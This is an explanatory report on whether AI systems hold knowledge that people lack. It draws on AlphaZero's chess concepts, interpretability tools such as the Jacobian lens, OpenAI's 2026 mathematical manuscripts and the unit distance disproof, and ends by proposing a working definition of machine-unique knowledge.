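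One example in the paper is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. In the grandmaster study, players learned only from examples. A talking AlphaZero could notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It could then introduce a concept under a new name, such as "super_chess_37", set puzzles on it and answer the player's questions. All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no experiments.

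The proposal does include a way to measure understanding. Let x be an input to the model and y its output, and let a function f assign each pair a value:

c = f(x, y)

For instance, c could be 1 if the model considers y a good answer to x and 0 if it doesn't. After the conversation, the person predicts c for new cases. The more often the predictions match the true values, the better the person understands the model's concept. If nobody can look up the true value of c, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring whether the person gets better at a practical task, such as winning at chess.

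These two tests measure different things. Someone who correctly predicts 90 of a model's next 100 ratings has learned how the model rates answers. If the model gives high ratings to flowery language, they have learned its bias and may be no better at writing. The practical test is harder to run, but it seems better in every case for machine-unique knowledge, because only a concept that is true of the task should make people better at it.

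Kim and colleagues also warn that models often can't accurately explain their own behavior, so a fluent explanation can be made up, like Gemma's Ancient Greek. They hope a person's questions would help uncover the real reason. Because testing people is expensive, they suggest using language models as the students during development. The "lack" experiment is a reason to be careful with this, because a model may respond correctly to an explanation that would mean nothing to a person, especially if teacher and student were trained on similar data.

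It can also be unclear whose concept the person is learning. When a model rates answers, what counts as "good" depends partly on the people who trained it and wrote the rating instructions. Kim and colleagues recommend worrying less about this and choosing the more useful test. That is sensible advice for teaching, but a claim of machine-unique knowledge requires some evidence that the concept did not come from people.

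### What a model can put into words

A model can explain only what it is able to report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied which internal representations those are, mainly in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works in three steps:

1. For one layer of the model, they calculate how a slight change in the activations would affect the final layer, at that point in a text and at later ones.
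2. They average this effect over 1,000 texts and combine it with the model's own way of turning its final layer into words. The result is a direction vₜ for each token t in the vocabulary.
3. For a new text with activations z, they calculate vₜ·z for every token. The highest scores show which words the model is inclined to say, even if it never says them.

Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one sentence and isolates what the model could output about a concept in general.

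When the model completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked for 70 percent of 50 similar questions, so the model uses these representations in its reasoning.

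The researchers then tested how much of a concept's representation the model can report. They split each of the model's full concept vectors into a combination of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance. When they swapped this part between concepts, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

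Some of this difference is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. But other experiments show that the model can use information without going through those directions. In one, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

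In another experiment, the model continued a text and broke the lines in the right places, which requires tracking their length. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly.

A model may be unable to report information that people already know, so this inability is not evidence of machine-unique knowledge. In these examples, the information was the language of a passage and the length of a line.

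The lens is also least useful for concepts that have no name. Each direction corresponds to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that many important concepts take several tokens to express. They have extended the lens to longer phrases, but a concept without a name might show up only as a mixture of loosely related words, or not at all.

Their results might help explain why some of Gemma's definitions failed. The word for frequent use of "like" closed 103 percent of the gap, but its description closed only 32 percent. Perhaps the word acted mainly through representations that Gemma could not report. That is speculation, because the two studies used different models and nobody has applied the lens to a trained word.

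### Quirks and discoveries

So far, none of these methods has found knowledge about the world that is new to people. The researchers chose the seven concepts themselves and could describe each in a plain English instruction, so the concepts were in H from the start, like the disguised "grandparent" rule that Metagol taught to students. This was a sensible way to test the method, since the researchers needed to know the right answer to check a definition.

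"Lack" is more interesting because nobody had planned it. People have now learned that the word shortens the answers of two Google models. It is doubtful that the models already knew this, because responding oddly to a word is a habit that doesn't help to solve any task. Ludwig and Mullainathan's network detected a habit of judges, whereas here people detected a habit of the models and so learned something about machines.

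A better test would start with a task at which a language model beats experts, such as predicting which of two treatments will work. Researchers could train a word on cases that the model gets right and experts get wrong, then ask the model to define the word. They would teach the definition to one group of people, give another group only the cases, and compare both groups on new cases with known outcomes. Delavari and colleagues did something similar with retinal photographs, but they had to come up with the descriptions themselves.

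It is uncertain whether a model could supply a useful definition in such a case. Hewitt writes in his blog post that nobody has worked out when self-verbalization succeeds, and he asks whether it is less likely to succeed on tasks that depend less on word choice. Flattery, refusals and the word "like" are easy to see in text, but the method would be most valuable for concepts that might not be, such as a sign that a treatment will work.

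## Mathematical results by AI systems in 2026

Mathematical results are easier to verify than most of the other cases, because a correct proof settles whether a claim is true. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, so some of what they found was new to people. It is less clear whether the systems used ideas that mathematicians lacked or applied familiar ideas more persistently.

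### The results and their standing

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average the equivalent of three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. It also revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

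One of the manuscripts' extraordinary claims is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported in October that the result would rule out zeros with a real part above 7/8, but that mathematicians had not confirmed it.

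Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. OpenAI says that a single AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The prompts matter for machine-unique knowledge because a useful hint in one would mean that part of the idea came from a person.

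On 8 September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

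OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* lists a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of a widely believed limit on the speed of algorithms, and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. The Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of physicists kept it private for about a month.

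### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof in Lean is code that starts from definitions and axioms. A program accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If the program works properly and the proof adds no dubious axioms, the final statement does follow. A human referee cannot be that certain about a proof of several hundred pages.

The guarantee covers only the statement as written in Lean. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which is unsolved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer mistakenly defined "prime" so that every odd number counts, Lean would accept a very short proof, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus another odd number. That proof would be valid but would not settle Goldbach's conjecture.

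People therefore still have to read the definitions and the final statement, but this is much less work than reading the proof. For ten results that OpenAI released in August, people had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages, according to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze.

A Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a difference in the Navier–Stokes result. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If so, someone who works through the paper may learn an argument that Lean has never checked.

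Lean also does not test whether a result is new or important. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting August results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. And mathematicians can learn from Lean that a theorem is true without understanding why, much as chess players could learn from an endgame table that two bishops beat a knight.

### Points one unit apart

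To find out what ideas a machine used, specialists have to read its proof closely. They have done this for the May 2026 disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which came from an internal OpenAI model and is not among the 722 manuscripts. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians give a shorter version of the proof and their separate opinions of it.

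The problem dates from 1946, when Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has 4 partners at that distance. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size raises this number to 12, because points that were 5 units apart are now 1 unit apart. Four of the 12 lie along the point's row and column, and the other eight are 3 grid steps away in one direction and 4 in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5².

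By choosing the distance well, Erdős could increase the number of partners without limit as n grew. But it increased very slowly, and the total number of pairs was about

n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount, and most experts believed him. The model disproved this by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

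### Changing the number system

Both constructions treat points as numbers. The point (3, 4) becomes 3 + 4i, where i² = −1, and a whole-number grid becomes a number system called the Gaussian integers. In this system, the prime 5 splits into two factors, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is one unit from zero. Other primes that split provide more numbers one unit from zero, and each of these numbers gives the points of a suitable grid another point one unit away.

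Erdős kept this number system and used more and more primes. Arul Shankar, one of the nine, explains that the model instead kept the set of primes fixed and used larger and larger number systems.

Two whole numbers specify a Gaussian integer. In a larger system of the kind the model used, an element takes 2f whole numbers to specify, and a suitable prime splits into f pairs of factors. Choosing one factor from each pair gives 2ᶠ combinations, many of which can lead to numbers of length 1. Each element also corresponds to a point in each of f planes. The construction keeps the elements whose points lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane, then draws them in just one plane. The systems are of a special type in which a number of length 1 in one plane has length 1 in all of them. Adding such a number to an element moves its point by only one unit in each plane, so most of the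 resulting points are still close enough to the centre to keep.

The number of points is then at most Bᶠ, and twice the number of pairs is at least Aᶠ, where A and B are constants. If A is larger than B, the exponent stays above 1 however large f becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that B is 1,000, A is 2,000 and the set is as large as the limit allows:

- With f = 10, there are 10³⁰ points with an average of at least 1,024 partners each.
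- With f = 20, there are 10⁶⁰ points with an average of more than a million partners each.

In both cases, the exponent is log 2,000 / log 1,000, or about 1.1.

Keeping A above B is difficult because large number systems can become so irregular that few of the 2ᶠ combinations correspond to actual numbers. The model used a known theorem of Golod and Shafarevich, which provides an infinite sequence of number systems whose irregularity stays limited.

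The gain is tiny. In the mathematicians' simplified version, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so n would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before the factor nᵋ reached 2. No computer could have found this by drawing points and counting pairs, so the model needed an argument.

### Was it a new idea?

The nine mathematicians mostly describe the proof as an ingenious combination of known tools. Alon and colleagues call the growing number systems a novel ingredient but trace the other main ideas to earlier work. Other researchers had used similar sequences of number systems to design codes and pack spheres. The simplified proof takes only a few pages, so it was not a long calculation either.

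Some people had come close to the idea. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using different number systems of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the prospect "very scary" because so many choices could go wrong. Will Sawin explains that others would have given up sooner because using more points in a single larger number system gives exactly Erdős's old bound, so nothing suggests that changing the system will help.

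Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of experts like the nine would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's solution, but they had no reason to try. Thomas Bloom makes a similar point by listing what a person would have needed: time for the problem, a willingness to bet that Erdős was wrong, faith in other number systems, and enough knowledge of the theory. If Wood and Bloom are right, people had the concepts but had not combined them in the right way. Of Schut and colleagues' three sources of superhuman ability, this is closest to new reasoning over existing knowledge.

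Shankar gives the model more credit. He calls the proof very "human" but extremely ingenious, and thinks it shows that models can have original ideas. Most of the model's written working, which he found deeply interesting, is a search for a counterexample. It includes a new idea about this problem, in words that any number theorist would understand, that the huge size of the number systems might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

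Timothy Gowers proposes measuring how difficult such a proof is to find by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Here the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, which would have surprised him because he had never considered that the conjecture might be false. Another, suggested by Sawin, would be to use number systems of growing size with primes of limited size. Gowers admits that he is speculating, but guesses that the full set would be fairly short, and much shorter than the set for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about a related problem. That proof brought unexpected tools into the field.

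*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that another model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, independently reached the same central approach without internet access. It took 15 rounds of exploration in a system that carried failed attempts and objections forward. If that is correct, more than one model could find the idea, which fits the view that its parts were already in the literature. But the researchers ran the test after OpenAI's announcement, so they knew the conjecture was false, which may have affected how they set up the run.

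### Learning from the proofs

Mathematicians learned the unit distance proof well enough to improve it. The model's proof used several primes, and after reading it Sawin saw that one was enough. He also worked out why the method runs into serious obstacles on two related problems. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a paper by Sawin that gives an explicit bound, as well as an online discussion of the best exponent that began the day after OpenAI's announcement. This comes close to Michie's ultra-strong learning, although people did much of the teaching themselves.

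Bloom asks whether the proof taught mathematicians anything about the problem, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful for such questions than they had suspected. But it introduced no powerful geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

Victor Wang points out that checking went smoothly because the simplified argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Some of the October manuscripts are much harder to learn from. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and would have rejected it if he had been a journal editor. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten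 of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work. OpenAI has promised clearer writing in future releases and money for workshops on the results.

Despite these complaints, the manuscripts may contain new ideas, because bad writing can hide them. But a proof that nobody can follow adds little to human knowledge beyond the fact that its theorem is true. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes that the expert assessments of the main Yang–Mills proof mostly checked that the Lean code matched the claims in ordinary language. He sees little sign in the material of the new ideas that the field needs. Woit is a severe critic of the announcement, which he calls a publicity stunt, and he had only looked through the material.

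### New facts, new methods and new concepts

A machine can add new facts, methods and concepts to mathematics, and the three are easy to confuse. A new fact is a true statement that nobody knew, such as that Erdős's conjecture is false. A new method is a reusable way of solving problems, such as fixing the primes and letting the number system grow. A new concept, in the strict sense, is an idea that existing terms cannot express briefly and that changes which questions people can ask. Schut and colleagues' broader definition would count the method as a concept too.

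An older example is the ideal, which goes back to Ernst Kummer's work in the 1840s. In some number systems, a number can be fully factorised in more than one way. When √−5 is added to the integers, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors splits further. Kummer introduced "ideal numbers" that make factorisation unique again, and later mathematicians developed them into ideals, a basic tool of number theory that the unit distance proof depends on.

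The unit distance result is clearly a new fact and, at least for this kind of problem, a fairly good example of a new method. While the disproof existed only in the model's output, it was probably the best-documented example of machine-unique knowledge in this report, because it is certainly true and many able people had failed to find it. It is not a new concept in the strict sense, and the other results of 2026 do not seem to include a clear example of one, though specialists have read only some of them. Gowers was relieved in May that the model had found a counterexample, because he thought a proof would have required a major new idea. OpenAI has since claimed proofs of several famous conjectures, and specialists could still find such an idea in one of them.

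A convincing example of a concept invented by an AI system would be a definition that specialists cannot find in earlier work and that shortens several proofs. People who learned it should also be able to solve problems they could not solve before. OpenAI's model might have concepts that never appear in its written proofs, but outsiders cannot search its activations for them, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's, until OpenAI gives them access. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* lists inventing concepts that designers did not specify as an unresolved problem in automated discovery, and traces the problem back to Douglas Lenat's programs of the 1970s and 1980s.

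### Invention in machine-learning research

There is some systematic evidence on novelty from another field. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had 20 AI models and 24 human experts propose experiments on eight machine-learning tasks, such as choosing training data. A separate model wrote the code and ran the experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. They then sorted final submissions into four classes:

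| Class | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a new way | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component absent from the literature | 0% |

None of the models' 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, were classified as Invented. Nor were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, including failed and rejected ones. Most of the more successful submissions were Composed. Modified submissions were rare until recently, with at most one in 30 from any model before GPT-5.6 Sol.

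The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was still 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, on average, as the best human attempt at each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). So models can outperform experts at designing experiments without inventing anything, and most of the nine mathematicians explain the unit distance proof the same way.

The experts invented nothing either, so the study does not show that people are more inventive than models. There were only 24 experts, so the 8 percent of their submissions classed as Modified probably represents about two. An AI model with web access sorted the submissions, and it may have found a precedent for almost anything. The tasks gave quick, clear scores and limited each attempt to 40 hours on one processor, which may favour reliable methods over risky new ideas. All eight tasks concern machine learning, so the results are weak evidence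 of how often models invent things in mathematics.

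## What the cases share and how each defines the gap

New combinations of known ideas could explain the unit distance proof and several of the other cases. Many people still expect machines to have concepts that humans lack, based on a general argument that does not depend on any one case.

### From superhuman ability to unknown concepts

The argument has three premises:

1. Some machines do better than every person at a task.
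2. Those machines learned from different data than people do, with different goals and different experience.
3. People formed their concepts to suit human needs, within human limits such as short memories and little time.

It concludes that a machine's advantage probably comes at least partly from concepts that people never had reason to form.

AlphaZero fits these premises well. It learned only from its own games, and Schut and colleagues say it also differs from people in its prior assumptions, objectives, time and computing capacity. A person with two minutes left on the clock benefits from a rule such as "keep the king safe", even if the rule is sometimes wrong, but AlphaZero has less need of such rules.

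Language models fit the second premise less well, because they learn mostly from what people have written. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that these models still differ from people at seven stages of forming a judgement, starting with the input. A model that reads a transcript gets no tone of voice, so it may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark. The paper concludes from these differences that language models only continue text plausibly and have no beliefs or models of the world, in which case the models would contain nothing for people to learn. That seems too strong, because the experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" suggests that a model can reason with intermediate facts. Still, the transcript example illustrates how different experience can leave a machine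 knowing less than people do.

Different training also need not lead to different concepts. AlphaZero shares many human concepts although, as *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* points out, it had no incentive to play like a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that this might happen because training data reflect regularities in the world, and a model can handle new cases only to the extent that it learns those regularities. People and machines that study the same game may therefore discover many of the same things, although the machine could also discover others.

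Human limits may even count against the conclusion, because concepts are most useful to someone with little data. Davies and Sankar (2026), in *The value of conceptual knowledge*, show this with a farmer who can run one trial to learn the effects of two fertilisers. Suppose both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, so that their effects have a correlation of ρ. If the farmer knows this, the best trial uses both together and reduces his average uncertainty about the two effects by

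(1 + ρ)²σ⁴ / 2((1 + ρ)σ² + s²)

where σ² is his initial uncertainty about each effect and s² is the noise in the trial. If he has no concept of nitrogen, he treats the effects as unrelated, which amounts to setting ρ to 0. With σ² and s² both equal to 1 and ρ equal to 0.8, the trial removes 58 percent of his uncertainty if he has the concept and 25 percent if he doesn't.

Davies and Sankar also prove that this advantage disappears as the number of trials grows without limit. A machine that has no concept at all could therefore, with enough data, outdo people who have the right one. An endgame table is an extreme example. Neural networks are less extreme because they can't store a separate answer for every case they will meet. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes training as a kind of compression, since the network ends up with rules that are shorter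 than a list of its training examples. The network therefore probably learns reusable patterns, but the argument gives no reason to think that people lack them.

### Olah's conjecture

Evan Hubinger (2019) reports in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah, an interpretability researcher who then led a team at OpenAI, thought very simple models were easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones were confusing because they lacked the capacity to represent the concepts they needed and relied on muddled versions. Better models had clearer concepts. For example, Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. He expected concepts to keep getting clearer until models reached about human level, after which the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

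Hubinger warned that this was his own interpretation, but Olah called it pretty accurate in the comments on the post. When someone there asked about AlphaGo Zero, Olah replied that it must have abstractions that Go players lack, though he called this wild speculation because he could not examine the program. He hoped that people could learn such abstractions with effort. He also said that ordinary image classifiers have unexpected abstractions, and that studying them had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart. So he seems to treat "alien" as a matter of degree, and a machine does not have to be superhuman to have unfamiliar concepts.

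Daniel Filan, another commenter, thought the evidence was weak. Image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but it is hard to be confident without knowing how they construct those concepts. He also noted that pictures designed to activate a single unit as strongly as possible can be unrecognizable.

Another weakness is that the comparison of image classifiers supports only the rising part of Olah's curve and gives no information about models beyond human level. AlphaZero is well beyond human level at chess and still has many human concepts. This doesn't refute the conjecture, because AlphaZero may have alien concepts too, but any shift away from human concepts is at least incomplete.

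### The eight cases

| Case | What the machine had | Evidence that people lacked it | Whether people learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tables | The result of best play from every position | Chess theory said a knight could draw against two bishops | They learned the result, and the winning method in part |
| Go after AlphaGo | Strong moves, for reasons nobody has traced | Professionals would rarely have chosen them | They play such moves, perhaps for other reasons |
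| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Directions in its activations that helped to teach a weaker network | Human games accounted for them less well than AlphaZero's games did | Four grandmasters improved, but there was no control group |
| Image patterns | Faint patterns that help to classify new pictures | People do not notice the alterations that carry them | No |
| Mugshots | A pattern that predicts judges' decisions | Known factors left much of the signal unexplained | They named two features, and most of the signal still has no name |
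| Medicine and biology | Signs of sex in the retina, and a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease in blood | Eye doctors guessed sex at about chance, and nobody had systematically tried the blood measure | They learned to tell the sex of about two retinas in three |
| New words | Trained tokens, and the odd synonym "lack" | Almost none, because researchers chose most of the concepts | Nobody tested this |
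| Mathematics in 2026 | A disproof of the unit distance conjecture | The problem had been open since 1946 | Yes, and they improved on it |

Storage explains the endgame tables completely. Search could explain move 37 and part of AlphaZero's advantage in chess. In the image, mugshot and retina cases, the networks did not search, so their advantage must come from something they learned.

A new way of weighing or combining known ideas covers more cases than either. It could account for move 37, the retina networks' advantage over doctors, the link between full faces and release from jail, and the link between fragment length and Alzheimer's disease. Even Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero plays differently from people because it has different expectations about which concepts matter in which positions. If that is right, players could know all of AlphaZero's concepts and still fail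 to find its moves.

The image patterns are the hardest to explain as combinations of known ideas, because nobody can say which ideas they combine. They could still be faint mixtures of familiar features, or artefacts. The new words don't bear on the argument, since the small models in those experiments were not superhuman at anything relevant.

### Five ways to detect the gap

Better performance is the easiest sign of machine-unique knowledge to measure, but it gives false positives whenever the advantage comes from storage or search. It also gives false negatives. The program that learned to beat KataGo loses to amateurs, yet it found a weakness that apparently no player had exploited. In the mugshot study, the legal staff and the network scored similarly in a small sample but seemed to rely on different information.

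Schut and colleagues looked instead for concepts that a sample of human games did not account for. Such a sample can leave out ideas people already know, and a new idea can seem familiar because its parts are old. Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will resemble existing concepts, because words already carry existing ideas.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) partly addresses this problem by scoring novelty twice. AI judges with web access compared the core mechanism of each research idea with earlier papers and rated its dissimilarity from 1 to 100. They separately rated how surprising it was, since even an idea close to earlier work can surprise experts. An idea unlike anything in print can still be obvious, perhaps because nobody thought it worth publishing, so a high score on dissimilarity alone is poor evidence that people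 lacked the idea.

The mugshot study measured the signal that remained after controlling for known factors. That remainder can include familiar factors that the researchers missed. It can also exclude part of a real discovery if one of the controls is correlated with it. For example, if well-groomed people also look competent, controlling for apparent competence attributes some of grooming's effect to a trait that psychologists already knew about.

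The lack of a word is a weaker sign. Kim and colleagues count even "neuron 1383 fires" as a machine concept, which English has no word for but which need not correspond to anything worth knowing. Conversely, the claim that "judges detain people with thin faces more often" uses only ordinary words, but apparently nobody had made it before.

Success in teaching seems to be the most demanding test, but learners may improve through practice or because they already partly knew the idea. They may also reach the machine's answers by different reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw a similar distinction between explanations that match only a network's outputs and those that also match its internal steps. Teaching can also fail when the knowledge is real. For example, MIPlain's rule for winning in three moves was correct, but people who saw it explained played worse.

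A control group removes some of these doubts. Davies and Sankar describe a related experiment in Uganda. Farmers who received data and the concepts to interpret them made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only data. This difference is hard to attribute to practice or to the data.

### Whose knowledge counts as human

A claim that "humans" lack some knowledge could refer to one person, to the best experts or to everything people have recorded, and it can be true of one and false of another. A beginner lacks most of what any chess program knows, but that gap doesn't matter here. The best experts are a better standard, though the ones consulted may come from the wrong field. Cancer researchers knew that the lengths of DNA fragments can reveal disease, for example, while a panel of Alzheimer's specialists might not have thought of it.

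The strictest standard is all recorded knowledge. It makes more sense to count only what somebody has worked out than everything that follows from what people have written down. Otherwise no theorem could be machine-unique, because every theorem follows from axioms that people already have. If two facts appear in separate papers that nobody has read together, people do not yet know what the facts imply together.

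A claim should therefore specify the group and how researchers checked what its members knew. "None of 15 legal staff mentioned it" is a much weaker claim than "no specialist had found it in 80 years", but both are clear.

The group may also have knowledge that its members use but can't state. People who sort chicks by sex know how to do it even if they can't describe the sign they rely on, so a machine that learned the same sign would have no unique knowledge. The judges are different, because having a habit isn't the same as knowing you have it. Unstated knowledge should count as human when it lets people do the same task as the machine, but not when human behaviour is only what the machine has learned about.

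The claim that people do not know something also needs a date. Researchers can investigate whether anyone knows it now by asking experts and searching the literature. Claiming that nobody could ever know it requires quite different evidence, because that is a claim about the limits of human understanding.

### A working definition

The following definition is this text's own synthesis of the eight cases. An item, which can be a fact, a method or a concept, is machine-unique relative to a named group of people at a given date if it meets four conditions:

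1. The machine represents it. Researchers can point to it in the machine's activations, its stored data or its written output.
2. The machine uses it. Changing or removing it changes how the machine does the task.
3. It is true of the world. It holds for cases other than those the machine learned from, over a range that the claim states.
4. The group lacks it. Nobody in the group can state it or reliably do what it enables the machine to do.

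Learnability gets a separate grade, because whether people can learn something does not affect whether they know it now:

| Grade | What people can do |
|---|---|
| Untested | Nobody has tried to teach it |
| Not learned | People have tried and do no better on new cases |
| Result only | People can repeat the answer but can't extend it to new cases |
| Usable | People who were taught it do better on new cases than a control group |
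| Extendable | People can improve it or apply it to new problems |

The grades are similar to Michie's test of whether people can use what a machine has learned, and they apply to a particular group and a particular way of teaching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that an AI teacher should consider what its student already knows, and Schut and colleagues chose world champions partly because new chess concepts might be just within their reach with help. A club player could be unable to use a concept that a champion can.

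The range in condition 3 matters because a pattern can hold in one place and fail elsewhere. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using slides from one Dutch hospital. Its AUC was 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 images from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. So most of what the network learned seems to concern cancer rather than one hospital's methods.

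Pizzochero and Ratti also measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the network's activations for each image from the second hospital and its activations for the ten most similar training images. The median distance was 0.11 for images the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. If other networks behave the same way, a pattern a machine has learned is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, where people would also have most to gain from it. The experiment used only one small network, and it was not a search for machine-unique knowledge, because pathologists had supplied all the labels.

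A single entry in an endgame table, such as a win from a position that nobody has analysed, meets all four conditions and so counts as a machine-unique fact, even if it is of little interest. The general rule that two bishops beat a knight does not qualify, because the table contains no entry for it. Anyone claiming that knowledge is machine-unique should therefore also state whether it is a fact, a method or a concept.

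### Full faces and move 37

The link between full faces and release from jail is a fairly good example of machine-unique knowledge. The network's predictions varied with how full a face looked, so it probably used fullness, but nobody tested whether changing fullness alone would change the predictions. The pattern held in further court records from the same county, and the legal staff had not mentioned it before seeing photographs. It is therefore probably a machine-unique fact about judges in Mecklenburg County, relative to that small group of staff, up to the time of the study. People could easily learn it because the words are familiar, but its grade is untested because the researchers didn't check whether people who knew about full faces got better at predicting decisions.

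Move 37 is a weaker case, although it is the usual example. The item has to be an idea behind the move, since anyone can place a stone on that point, and nobody has located such an idea in AlphaGo's activations or shown that the program used it. Filan wrote in his comment that, to his knowledge, all the new Go knowledge had come from watching programs play rather than from looking inside them. If the idea is only that an early shoulder hit on the fifth line can be good, it probably meets the last two conditions. But the published evidence doesn't settle the first two, so calling move 37 machine-unique knowledge is a guess about what was inside the program.

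### What happens when people learn

Once people learn an item, it leaves the gap and becomes shared knowledge (M∩H), as Schut and colleagues intended when they set out to expand H. The best evidence that people can learn an item is that they have learned it, but by then it is no longer machine-unique. Researchers therefore have to establish beforehand that people lack it, so the grandmasters' scores before the teaching phase matter as much as their scores after it.

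An item can leave the gap for one group and stay in it for another. If the four grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concepts, other players still lacked them until the puzzles were published. Publication also makes later tests harder, because a model trained after May 2026 that disproves the unit distance conjecture may have had the proof in its training data.

The documented cases probably make machine-unique knowledge look easier to learn than it is. People can describe the unit distance proof or the link with full faces in detail only because they have learned them. Whatever remains in the gap is missing from these cases, and some of it may be missing because it is harder to learn.

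## Whether some machine concepts are beyond human understanding

People may fail to learn a machine's concept because nobody has explained it well, or because no explanation would ever work for them. Observing the failure is not enough to tell which reason applies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an "alien concept" as one that matters to a model's computation but is fundamentally incomprehensible to people, so the term excludes concepts that have only been explained badly.

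Other researchers use "alien" more loosely. Hewitt and colleagues write that AlphaZero's chess concepts were "alien, but learnable", which is a contradiction under the stricter definition. Olah's alien concepts would not meet that definition either if people could learn them with effort, as he hoped.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important to an intelligence's behaviour if its implicit knowledge falls within some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions allow people help such as unlimited time, concise explanations and memory devices.

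They offer no argument that either version of the principle is true, and invite others to define its terms and then prove or refute it. They state it because mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks by their internal workings, can succeed only if at least the weak version is true. That makes the principle important to researchers but no more likely to be true.

The strong version of the principle is hard to assess until someone says what the complexity class contains. It is true by definition if the class contains only intelligences that people can understand, but extremely bold if the class contains every machine that anyone could build.

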